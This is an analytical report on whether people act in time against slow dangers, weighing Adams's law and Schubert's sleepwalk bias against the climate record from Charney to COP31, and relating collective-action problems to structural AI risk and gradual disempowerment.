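# Climate change and other slow collective-action failures, and what they imply for structural AI risk

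## The claim that people act once they know the stakes

Climate change worsens over decades, and so does antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. Nuclear arsenals have posed a constant threat since the mid-twentieth century. Scientists and governments have known about all three dangers for decades. Reducing any of them takes effort from many countries at once, but each country would rather leave that effort to the others. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause similar harms, which would arise from competition and ordinary incentives rather than from a single accident or malicious user. We don't know whether people would act together in time to prevent such harms, and their response to the older dangers is the obvious place to look for evidence.

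Many people expect humanity to act in time against any slow danger once it knows the stakes. Supporters of this view, which this report calls the mobilization claim, point to the many predicted catastrophes that never happened. Critics cite climate change, antimicrobial resistance and nuclear disarmament as counterexamples, because governments have not met their own goals despite decades of knowledge about the stakes.

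### Adams's law

Scott Adams, the cartoonist who created *Dilbert*, gave the bluntest version of the claim, which he called the Law of Slow-Moving Disasters. It holds that "whenever humanity can see a slow-moving disaster coming", people work out how to escape it. Adams often made forecasts, and Minton (2026), in *The Dilbert Future in Retrospect*, graded 65 of his comic predictions about the twenty-first century.

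Adams gave four examples. The English economist Thomas Malthus warned that a growing population would run out of food, but farmers improved their technology. When Adams was a child, people generally assumed that a nuclear war would destroy the world, but so far that has not happened. Forecasters expected oil to run out, but drillers kept finding new ways to extract it. Others expected US debt to destroy the country's economy, but when Adams wrote, the deficit was shrinking and the stock market was surging. A reader quoted this list in a comment on *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a 2016 post by the philosopher Stefan Schubert on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI.

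Adams also applied the law to AI. In a phone interview described in *Review of Scott Adams’ “How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big”*, he called the Singularity (a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind) very probable. He thought it would likely turn out all right, because "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed". He took the same view of global warming. *The Future?*, a post from the American advocacy group FreedomWorks, includes his blog remark that no climate model can predict human resourcefulness. A columnist in The American Interest (2010) also accepted the science of climate change but doubted the predictions of doom, because the world had already been through repeated Malthusian panics.

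The four examples are weaker than they look, and readers of Schubert's post disputed several of them. One pointed out that Adams had confused the debt with the deficit. The deficit is what a government borrows in a year, while the debt is the running total, which kept growing. Another objected that Malthus had predicted hunger only if population grew without limit, and had said that this need not happen. Food did not run out, but that is poor evidence that people saw a disaster coming and mobilized against it. According to *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), the trends that Malthus generalized did not generalize, and farmers can already feed the roughly 10.5 billion people at which world population should peak later this century.

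The most telling reply was about the nuclear example. The reader wrote that after decades of standoff and several near-launches, the Soviet Union collapsed peacefully, which nobody had foreseen, let alone planned. If that outcome owes more to luck than to foresight, it cannot support a law that people act once they know the stakes.

### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert's own argument is more careful than Adams's. He wrote that people who predict the future often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a bad outcome, and so picture everyone sleepwalking into it. He named this error sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, forecasts of environmental disaster and scarce resources, and Y2K, the fear that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the start of 2000. Schubert held that in most or all of these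 cases, a catastrophe was possible and determined effort prevented it.

Schubert suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to break it. People also confuse predictions, which are what a forecaster would bet on, with warnings, which are what the forecaster expects if nobody acts. A warning mistaken for a prediction is too pessimistic. He added that forecasters may have a reason to blur the two. Everyone knows that somebody will act, so a warning about the results of inaction has little force, whereas a flat prediction of disaster moves people. Forecasters may predict disaster because doing so can prompt people to prevent it.

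Suppose, for example, that a danger carries an 80% chance of disaster if nobody acts, that an all-out effort would cut the chance to 10%, and that people make the effort only when forecasters put the chance above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then lowers the true chance to 10%, and any other forecast leaves it at 80%, so no forecast can be right. A forecast can be right if people respond by degrees. If each point on the forecast takes 0.6 of a point off the true chance, a forecast of 50% leaves a true chance of 80 − 0.6 × 50, which is 50%. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's, compares the problem to aiming at a target that moves whenever one fires, and recommends conditional predictions. In the first example, forecasters would state both numbers, 80% without the effort and 10% with it, and both would remain correct whatever people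 did. Schubert's worry still applies, though, because conditional forecasts are also warnings and may move fewer people to act.

A predicted disaster that did not happen may have been a false alarm, a real danger that people averted, or a real danger that passed by luck. Only averted dangers support the claim that people act once they know the stakes, and the absence of a disaster is not enough to show which of the three it was.

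When a reader brought up the law, Schubert replied that he was claiming less than Adams did. He called sleepwalk bias a *pro tanto* consideration, meaning one that stronger reasons may outweigh. It suggests that people are somewhat too pessimistic on average, but it doesn't show that they always avoid disaster. Schubert allowed that, all things considered, people might even be too optimistic about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. He also warned against relaxing because of his argument, since optimistic predictions can defeat themselves just as pessimistic ones can.

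Other readers supplied disasters that people did walk into. Diplomats had more than a month to stop the crisis that became the First World War. The crew of the *Titanic* had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats, and did not fill them. Schubert answered that such cases show sleepwalking, which he had never denied, and that his subject was the gap between how often it happens and how often people expect it. He did go on to list circumstances that make it more likely:

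- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- The people who would have to act cannot easily observe it coming. Schubert's examples were the financial crisis and, possibly, artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work).
- Voters can see it but care more about immediate concerns.
- Conflict stands in the way, or each party waits for the others to pay.
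- The problem turns out to be technically harder than it first seemed.

His list includes climate change twice, as a case of weak salience and as a case of waiting for others to pay. So the most thoughtful defender of the optimistic view had already marked its leading counterexample as a likely failure. He sensibly concluded that forecasters should model each danger separately, because they tend to expect about the same amount of sleepwalking everywhere when the real amount varies a good deal.

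### Why people can know and still not act

Adams treated slowness as an advantage because it gives people warning, but others see it as the obstacle. An essay for Oxford University Press (2014) attributes the problem to human perception. People respond to sudden movements of middle-sized objects, it argues, and would have dealt with carbon dioxide by now if it were green and smelled bad. A report from the Wilson Center, an American research institute, focuses on institutions. It defines "slow problems" as deterioration over decades, generations or centuries, which is longer than governments budget or plan for. Political appointees in the US government stay two years on average and give such problems low priority, if they notice them at all. Both sources offer explanations rather than measurements, but they make it doubtful that early warning helps as much as Adams assumed.

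Better information could in principle fix inattention, but incentives are harder to change. Suppose ten households live on a river that floods, and every $100 spent on a levee prevents $300 of damage, or $30 for each household. If all ten pay $100, each avoids $300 of damage and is $200 better off. But a household that pays nothing while the other nine pay still avoids $270 of damage, and a household that pays alone loses $70. Whatever the others do, each household is $70 better off not paying. This is a **collective-action problem**, in which everyone would gain if all acted, but each does better by leaving the effort to others. A household that benefits from the levee without helping to pay for it is **free-riding**. The levee, like a stable climate, is a **public good**, meaning that nobody can be kept from benefiting and one person's use leaves no less for others.

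A **commons** differs in that use depletes it. An angler on a shared lake keeps every extra fish they catch but bears only a fraction of the loss to the stock. Antibiotic effectiveness is a commons in this sense because each use adds a little to the resistance everyone later faces.

In two of Adams's successes, people had a private reason to do what the world needed, with or without warnings like Malthus's. A farmer who raises yields sells more grain, and a driller who reaches new oil sells the oil. None of the ten households has such a reason, though all ten can read the flood forecast.

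Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, listed structure alongside accidents and misuse as a source of danger. **Structural AI risk** is harm that arises from the incentives and competition around AI, with no single accident or malicious user behind it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it. Similarly, shop owners may all want Sundays off, but none can close alone while their rivals stay open. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, expected market pressure to push firms into releasing models even when they understand internally that outsized harm is probable. If so, knowing the stakes would not stop them, but this is a prediction,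 and *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026) described the structural risks of AI agents in particular as still mostly theoretical.

Gradual disempowerment is a structural risk on the largest scale, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which developed the concept, considers the mobilization claim in the form of an objection that people would notice and coordinate to stop the loss. The paper answers "Not necessarily", because companies that gain from replacing people could use their growing wealth to sway the governments and public opinion that might restrain them.

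### Three versions of the claim

"People act once they know the stakes" can mean at least three things, and a history of inaction bears on each of them differently.

On the simplest reading, the claim is that people always act once they understand a danger. Adams's wording commits him to this, since "whenever" and "any" allow no exceptions, and a single clear case of a danger that people understood and left to grow would refute him. A defender can weaken "always" to "usually", which is more plausible but harder to test, because it requires a representative set of warnings and their outcomes. One of Schubert's readers proposed collecting such a set but conceded how difficult it would be. Three cases picked because they are failures cannot show how often people act on what they know, but they can show that knowledge is not sufficient and help to show what was missing.

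A more guarded version of the claim is that knowing the stakes is enough when a remedy is affordable. Refuting it requires a case in which people knew the stakes and had an affordable remedy but still did too little. The word "affordable" is ambiguous, though. The levee is worth its cost to the ten households together, but not to any one of them building it alone. It can therefore refute the claim if "affordable" means affordable to the group, but not if it means worthwhile for each party acting alone. On that second meaning, the claim amounts to little more than the observation that people do what benefits them. The claim becomes untestable if its defenders decide whether a remedy was affordable only after seeing the outcome.

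The remaining reading is that humanity can steer events if it acts together, whether or not it does. This is **latent collective control**. Kulveit and colleagues list some of the ways people deliberately steer an economy, including boycotts, strikes, buying in line with their values, and preferring some employers to others. Most of these go unused most of the time, but they remain available.

A group's failure to act does not by itself show that it lacks the power to act. When everyone at a concert stands up to see over the row in front, they could all sit down and see just as well, and the fact that they keep standing does not show that they are unable to sit. Showing that a group lacks latent control would take other evidence, such as determined joint attempts that failed, or proof that no combination of feasible actions would have worked. Long inaction is some evidence if people were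 trying to coordinate all that time and could not, because the difficulty of agreeing then begins to look like a limit on the power itself.

This reading is the easiest to defend, but it gives the least assurance about the future, because a power that humanity never uses leads to the same outcome as having none. Having the power still matters for what people should attempt. Whether it lasts also matters, since the means of influence that depend on human labour would weaken if employers no longer needed human workers.

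### Four questions for every case

Arguments over Adams's law tend to stall on the meaning of "fixed". In a comment on the interview with Adams, one reader listed disasters that people had not fixed in time, including tobacco, overfishing, the African slave trade and, though its outcome was not yet known, antibiotic resistance. A second reader asked what "in time" could mean for most of these, and suggested that smoking might count as fixed because American deaths from it had fallen after decades of regulation and education. A third replied that smoking was killing more people worldwide every year, six decades after scientists had established the danger, and that a problem that is still getting worse is not fixed by any definition. The second and third readers were measuring different populations over different periods. Asking the same four questions about every case makes such differences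 clear.

*When were the stakes known, and to whom?* Decades can pass between a chemist's paper, a minister's briefing and a headline that voters read, and people can respond only to what they themselves know. The word "humanity" hides these differences. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticize research on existential risk for speaking of humanity as a whole while resting on values that most people do not share. In the case of the slave trade, the reader who defended the speed of abolition counted from 1783, when the Quakers turned against slavery. His opponent counted from the early 1500s, arguing that the slavers had known what they were doing from the beginning.

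If there was no workable remedy, a poor result is weak evidence of how willing people were to act. Whether a remedy was workable depends on its cost and who would pay, as well as on whether it was technically possible. The levee example shows why it matters who would pay.

A response that looks weak after five years may only need more time, but that explanation no longer holds after forty. On climate, Davis Vanguard's *Why Aren't We More Alarmed by the Coming Climate Crisis?* (2026) repeats the writer David Wallace-Wells's observation that more than half of all carbon from fossil fuels has entered the air in the past three decades, and that people have therefore done as much damage knowingly as in ignorance.

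*How does the result compare with the stated goal, and with the counterfactual?* The counterfactual is what would probably have happened without the action. Both comparisons are necessary because they can give opposite answers. Governments may miss their own target by a wide margin and still have prevented a great deal of harm, or they may meet a target so modest that they would have met it without acting. The actors chose the stated goal themselves, so using it avoids an argument about what outsiders may demand of them. The counterfactual is harder to establish. With Y2K, an investigator could compare repaired computers with unrepaired ones. The world has one atmosphere and has had one Cold War, so for dangers on that scale the comparison depends on models and judgement, and people who disagree about the danger will often disagree about those too.

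## Climate change: what was known and what was done

Climate change has the fullest record of the three dangers, because governments have set numerical goals for it since 1992 and measured their emissions against them. Scientists could estimate the size of the problem by 1979. Annual greenhouse-gas emissions have nonetheless grown by more than half since 1990, and governments have lost the chance to hold warming close to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels throughout this century. But projections of warming by 2100 under current policies have fallen by about a degree since 2015, though policy accounts for only part of the drop.

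### What scientists and governments knew

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide (CO2), which traps heat that would otherwise escape to space. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the Earth by several degrees. In 1958 the American chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring CO2 continuously on a Hawaiian volcano, and he soon found that its concentration was rising year by year. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers told him in 1965 that fossil fuels might noticeably change the climate by 2000.

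In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, searched the climate models of the day for any oversight that would make the projected warming negligible, and found none. The panel estimated that a doubling of CO2 would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave the same best estimate with a narrower likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

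Each doubling of CO2 adds about the same amount of warming, so the eventual rise is roughly 3°C times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the new concentration and the old one. CO2 has gone from about 280 parts per million before industrialization to about 425 today, a ratio of 1.52, and 3 × log₂(1.52) is 1.8°C. Warming so far is about 1.4°C, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). The two figures need not match, because the oceans take decades to warm, other greenhouse gases add heat, and haze from pollution reflects some sunlight. Charney's panel drew particular attention to the ocean delay, which means people do not feel the full effect of their emissions until long after releasing them.

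Governments took up the subject in the following decade. In 1988 two UN agencies founded the IPCC, and the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that warming had already begun. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC concluded that people would have to cut emissions of CO2 and other long-lived gases by more than 60% immediately just to keep concentrations from rising. In 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Industrialized countries also accepted a non-binding aim of returning to their 1990 emissions by 2000. Nearly every state joined the convention, so governments could not claim ignorance of the problem after 1992.

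The Global Carbon Project, a research network that tracks emissions, supplies the yearly totals for fossil CO2, rounded here to the nearest billion tonnes.

| Year | Event | Fossil CO2 emitted that year (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | 20 |
| 1988 | Founding of the IPCC | 22 |
| 1992 | UN climate convention | 23 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 24 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 35 |
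| 2025 | Ten years after Paris | 38 |

A little under 60% of all fossil CO2 emissions have occurred since 1990, and roughly 70% since 1979, the year of the Charney report.

Fossil CO2 is the largest part of the problem, but methane, nitrous oxide and other gases also contribute. To count them together, researchers convert each gas into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming over a century. On that measure, the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the latest assessment by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Growth has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016. Those rates imply emissions of roughly 35 billion tonnes in 1990 and 54 billion in 2015.

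### What Kyoto and Paris bound states to do

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was the first treaty to set legal limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Industrialized countries agreed to bring their emissions of six gases about 5% below 1990 levels on average from 2008 to 2012. Each country had its own target, and any that missed it had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits.

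The penalty did not bind a country that stayed out or left. Before the negotiations ended, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, withdrew in 2011. The 36 countries that took part to the end all complied, nine of them by buying credits from abroad. But much of their combined cut came from the collapse of heavy industry in Russia and eastern Europe in the early 1990s, before the protocol existed. China's fossil emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012. Fewer countries took part in a second round of targets for 2013 to 2020, which did not gain legal force until 31 December 2020, the day it expired.

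Kyoto therefore had strict rules and narrow membership. The Paris Agreement of 2015 reversed this. Almost every state joined and adopted the goal of holding warming "well below" 2°C while pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country writes its own pledge, a **nationally determined contribution (NDC)**. Countries must submit a new NDC every five years, make it more ambitious than the last, and report on their progress, but they are not obliged to achieve what they pledge. The agreement's negotiators hoped that publicity and repeated rounds would lead countries to pledge more.

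The rounds of pledges have been disappointing. New pledges were due in February 2025, but 95% of countries missed the deadline, according to *UNEP*, an earlier Carbon Brief article (Tandon and Keating, 2025). By September of that year, 64 parties had submitted or announced a new pledge. Only 13 countries, which together produce less than 1% of global emissions, had updated their targets for 2030. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, said that every five-year cycle so far had fallen short, according to Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). A year later, about two-thirds of countries had submitted new pledges. Among members of the G20, a group of major economies, only Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United States had not set targets for 2035, and only Mexico had strengthened its target for 2030.

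Meeting a pledge also doesn't show that a country made much effort. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) lists six G20 members that UNEP expects to meet their 2030 targets under current policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. India's target is for emissions relative to the size of its economy, and its total emissions will probably rise even if it meets that target. Russia and Türkiye had pledged less than their existing policies were already likely to deliver, as Tandon and Keating noted. By contrast, the United States promised under President Biden to cut emissions 61% below 2005 levels by 2035, but it had achieved only 17% when the Trump administration abandoned the target, according to Nation Thailand.

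### Where emissions and warming stand

UNEP has published an *Emissions Gap Report* every year since 2010, comparing projected emissions with what the temperature goals require. The 2026 edition, published on 21 October, projects that warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 and keep rising afterwards if current policies continue. The figure would be 2.6°C if every country delivered its pledge and then kept up similar efforts. It would be 2.1°C if countries also met their promises to reach net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit.

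Warming could exceed these projections. Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026) quotes UNEP as giving a 66% chance that warming stays within 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that it goes higher. The 2.1°C figure also depends on promises with little legal backing. According to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, only 17.7% of global emissions are covered by net-zero pledges in binding legislation.

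UNEP had long measured the gap against scenarios with "no or limited" overshoot, in which warming passes 1.5°C by less than a tenth of a degree before coming back down. It now considers those scenarios impossible, and this finding drew the most attention. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reprints much of UNEP's summary, gives the best case still available as a 66% chance that warming peaks at no more than 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance that it returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

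The cuts that this would take are much larger than those countries have promised. All the figures below are reductions from 2025 levels.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the lowest overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% | 45% | 69% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% | 37% |
| Full delivery of current pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% | – |

The pledges are too weak to limit warming even to 2°C. To follow the 1.5°C path, countries would have to cut emissions by 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035. If they had started in 2019, cuts of 5.0% a year would have been enough and would have produced a better result. They would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air over the century and store it permanently, equal to about eight years of emissions at the 2024 rate. UNEP doubts that removal on this scale is possible. Every five years of delay at current emissions adds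 around 0.1°C to peak warming.

Emissions were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, but UNEP is not ready to call this a turning point. Fossil fuel emissions rose slightly, and the total held steady mainly because emissions from land use fell, partly due to fewer wildfires. The estimate is also uncertain by 5.5 billion tonnes either way, far more than the change from one year to the next. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

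### Why the policy gap seemed to narrow

These assessments describe two gaps. The *emissions gap* is the difference between what countries have pledged and what a temperature goal requires, while the *implementation gap* is the difference between those pledges and what current policies will probably deliver. The implementation gap appeared to shrink in 2026, but according to the Mail & Guardian, most of the change came from the departure of the United States rather than from governments doing more to keep their pledges.

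The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026. UNEP then replaced the American pledge in the global total with the higher emissions implied by current US policies. This moved the American shortfall from the implementation gap to the emissions gap, because the US no longer had a pledge to miss and the remaining pledges added up to a smaller cut in emissions. Tandon and Keating had given the figures for this change in advance. They are for 2030, in billion tonnes, and cover pledges that do not depend on foreign aid.

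| | With the US pledge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| From current policies to pledges | 5 | about 3 |
| From pledges to a 2°C path | 12 | about 14 |
| From current policies to a 2°C path | 17 | about 17 |

The bottom row, which matters most for the climate, did not change. After excluding the accounting effect, UNEP found little overall progress in aligning policies with pledges.

The estimated emissions gap for 2035 has also shrunk, regardless of what governments did, because UNEP now measures it against a more lenient scenario. UNEP puts the gap at 16 billion tonnes for the lowest-overshoot scenario, counting pledges that depend on foreign support. Measured against the 1.5°C scenario from the previous year's report, it would have been 25 billion. The older scenario assumed that countries had started making deep cuts in 2020. They had not, so UNEP replaced it with one in which the cuts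 start in 2025 and the peak is higher.

The withdrawal has a small but measurable effect on warming. The UNEP report's lead author, Anne Olhoff, estimated that the change in US policy would add about 0.1°C by the end of the century. UNEP now expects US emissions in 2030 to be almost 0.9 billion tonnes higher than under the previous administration's policies, according to Common Dreams. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reported that US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, because of higher electricity demand and a return to coal. The US government said it did not endorse the UNEP report's analysis or conclusions, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

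### How COP31 ended

A month after that assessment, governments met in Antalya, Türkiye, for COP31, the annual conference under the climate convention. Türkiye held the presidency and Australia led the negotiations. The talks ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without a cover decision, the overarching text that sets out a conference's political conclusions. Governments did not reach the consensus needed to adopt the proposed version, known as the Antalya Pact.

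The central dispute was over the call for a transition away from fossil fuels, which countries had already agreed at COP28 in Dubai in 2023. The last draft in Antalya acknowledged that warming would overshoot 1.5°C, but it did not mention fossil fuels, though it kept references to capturing carbon from their use. The European Union (EU), Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reported.

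Participants disagree about who was to blame. The EU said it could not support a text that ignored the role of fossil fuels and weakened earlier commitments. According to conference presidency sources cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, Türkiye had offered three compromise texts and Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, but the EU then raised new objections over trade.

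Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, also blamed the EU. They wrote for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that takes the side of developing countries. In their account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the text referred to the transition, and claimed that 130 countries supported a "roadmap" for it, although negotiating blocs with more than 100 members between them did not support one. Many developing countries were ready to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance and on the EU's carbon tariff, and some considered the European demands hypocritical because Europe had turned to Africa for gas.

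Both accounts that blame the EU rest on unnamed sources with a stake in the quarrel, and they differ over what the EU refused. The presidency said the EU refused trade provisions, while Chatterjee and Kung reported that it objected to the absence of the fossil-fuel language. The EU's explanation fits the draft, which omitted fossil fuels, but leaves unresolved the claim that Saudi Arabia had offered wording. Panama and the Marshall Islands also objected. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, attributed the failure to wider rifts over climate finance and equity. The head of Greenpeace's delegation was glad to have stopped a bad deal but called the outcome a failure for the communities most exposed to climate change.

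The conference did reach agreement on 36 other agenda items. According to Hürriyet Daily News, delegates:

- moved the Adaptation Fund, which pays for protection against climate damage, fully under the Paris Agreement;
- set rules for a work programme on climate finance in 2027 and 2028;
- extended for three years a programme on helping workers and communities through the energy transition;
- adopted guidance on international carbon markets.

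They also set up a task force to improve the indicators that measure how well countries are preparing for a warmer climate. These decisions deal mostly with money, adaptation and procedure. Countries could not agree on extending the work programme on cutting emissions or on guidance about what a national pledge should contain, so both issues go to the next conference, in Addis Ababa in 2027.

### The case that the response was partial

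Projected warming has nevertheless fallen since countries adopted the Paris Agreement. Tandon and Keating report from UNEP's 2025 assessment that the policies in force at the time would have led to warming of just below 4°C, compared with 2.8°C under current policies. UNEP called the agreement "pivotal" in this change. A difference of more than a degree is large, given that each tenth of a degree raises the risk of irreversible damage to ice sheets, ocean circulation and coral reefs.

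Clean energy has grown faster than the optimists expected. Since 2015, renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as in UNEP's scenarios from that year, and solar capacity seven times as fast. The world still burns more coal, oil and gas each year, but their use has grown more slowly than forecasters predicted a decade ago. In its 2025 report, UNEP projected for the first time that China's emissions would peak that year, because new renewable power was outpacing the growth in demand. Preliminary data show that China's emissions rose in 2025, so that year could be the peak, but confirming it will require data from later years.

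Direct evidence on policy comes from studies that compare emissions under a policy with an estimate of emissions without it. UNEP compiled more than 220 such studies. Electricity-sector policies had cut emissions by 9% on average. Carbon taxes and trading schemes, in which companies buy and sell permits to emit, were associated with reductions of 5% to 13%, though results varied widely by design and location. These reductions are useful, but they are measured against a baseline that may be rising. If a sector's emissions would otherwise grow by 2% a year, a one-off cut of 9% would be offset in less than five years.

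The IPCC's 2022 assessment estimated how much climate policy had reduced emissions worldwide. It added up separate estimates for taxes, regulations and similar instruments, and found that they avoided at least 1.8 billion tonnes a year. It also cited a broader estimate of 5.9 billion tonnes in 2016, based on the number of climate laws that countries had passed. Global emissions were about 54 billion tonnes at that time, so the two figures mean that the world emitted between 3% and 10% less than it would have without climate policy. The higher figure is less certain, since countries that pass many climate laws may differ from others in ways that also affect their emissions.

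### How much of the improvement is due to policy

The fall in projected warming from almost 4°C to 2.8°C overstates what governments did, because some of it comes from changes in how researchers calculate it. The clearest example is UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), which accounts for a quarter of the fall. It put warming under current policies at 2.8°C, down from 3.1°C a year earlier, and reported a similar drop for the pledges. Changed methods produced about 0.1°C of that improvement, and new pledges and policies produced the other 0.2°C, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. The American withdrawal then cancelled 0.1°C of the gain on pledges.

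Revisions can also raise the projections. The 2025 report projected 2.3–2.5°C of warming if countries fully delivered their pledges. The 2026 figure is higher, at 2.6°C, partly because of the United States and partly because researchers revised their estimates of past emissions upwards. So one year's split is a poor guide to the whole decade. Dividing the change properly would require rerunning the 2015 projection with present-day methods, and then again with present-day policies but 2015 solar panel prices.

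Even that would not cleanly separate policy from technology, because policy made much of the technology cheap. The price of solar modules fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012. In a 2018 study, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik attributed roughly 60% of the decline to policies that enlarged the market. Subsidies in a few countries lowered the price everywhere, including in countries with no climate policy. A power company that now builds a solar farm because it is the cheapest option is acting in its own interest, much like the farmers and drillers in Adams's examples, but earlier governments had paid to create that option.

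The evidence therefore supports a rough ranking of causes but not precise shares. Changed methods explain a minority of the recent fall in projected warming. Most of the rest comes from policy and cheaper technology, and policy is partly responsible for the cheaper technology. Progress has also slowed lately. The OECD's index of climate action grew by only 1% in 2024, continuing a slowdown that began in 2021, and UNEP's figure for current policies did not improve between 2025 and 2026.

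### The four questions

Specialists and some officials knew the stakes of climate change by 1965, and the Charney panel had quantified the danger by 1979. Scientists at the oil company Exxon were making similar projections for its managers by the early 1980s. Newspaper readers heard about the danger in 1988, when Hansen's testimony made front pages, and governments acknowledged it by treaty in 1992. Any test of whether people act on what they know should therefore start from 1992.

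*Was there a workable remedy?* A partial one existed in 1992. Countries could save energy, slow deforestation and build nuclear power stations, which already supplied about three-quarters of France's electricity. Solar power was far too expensive to matter. By 2022 the IPCC judged that measures costing $100 or less per tonne could halve global emissions by 2030, and that more than half of this reduction would cost under $20 per tonne. The remedy has therefore become much more affordable for the world as a whole. Whether a country acting alone would gain more than it spends is a separate question, as it was for each of the ten households and their levee.

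*Has there been enough time?* Thirty-four years have passed since the convention. A coal-fired power station typically runs for about forty, so countries could have replaced most of the 1992 fleet as it wore out. They needed longer for steel, cement and aviation, where clean alternatives are still scarce. Slow technological change can excuse some of the remaining emissions, but not the coal plants that countries have built since 1992.

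Governments have missed their own 1.5°C goal, unless they can later remove carbon on a scale that nobody has attempted. They can still meet the 2°C goal, but their current pledges are not enough to do so. Yearly emissions are probably between a few per cent and a tenth lower than they would have been without climate policy. Projected warming is also lower, by an amount that is hard to estimate but almost certainly less than the full 1.2°C. People did act once they knew the stakes, but they acted late and did too little to stop emissions from growing.

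## Why knowledge of climate change did not bring enough cuts

Governments acknowledged the danger of climate change in a 1992 treaty, yet emissions kept growing. Political scientists offer two main explanations. The older one is that countries free-ride, each hoping the others will cut emissions instead. The newer one is that climate policy depends mainly on conflict within each country, between people who would gain from it and people who would lose. The evidence suggests that domestic conflict explains much of the difference between countries and most of the sudden policy reversals, while free-riding helps explain why even willing governments do less than the world needs. Both explanations can hold even when everyone knows of the danger, although officials long underestimated how much damage climate change would do.

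### What one country gains by cutting alone

A country that cuts its emissions pays for the cut, but the whole world shares the benefit. Cutting a tonne of emissions in India helps the American climate as much as cutting a tonne in the United States (Houser, Larsen and Greenstone, 2023, *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas*).

Suppose that cutting a tonne of CO2 costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide. A country that bears 2% of the damage saves itself only $4, so it loses $46 on each tonne it cuts. If fifty such countries each cut a tonne, each pays $50, avoids 50 × $4 = $200 of damage and ends up $150 better off. But a country that stays out while the other 49 cut avoids $196 of damage and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, each country is $46 better off not cutting. A country gets back 8 cents of every dollar it spends on cuts, less than the 30 cents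 each household got back on the levee.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups provide too little of a shared benefit unless something rewards those who contribute or punishes those who don't. He allowed for an exception when one member gains so much that it will pay for the benefit by itself. In the example, such a country would have to bear at least a quarter of the world's climate damage, since a quarter of $200 is $50. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, also thought that global public goods are easiest to provide when one dominant country or a small group takes the lead. They saw no such group for the climate, because China and the United States together produced only about a third of net emissions.

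In the model, even a country acting purely for itself will cut any tonne that costs less than $4. It will also cut the $50 tonne if closing a coal plant clears soot from the air and saves the country more than $46 in medical costs. If engineers lower the cost of the cut enough, as they have with solar power, the country will make it without a treaty.

### Treaties, tariffs and clubs

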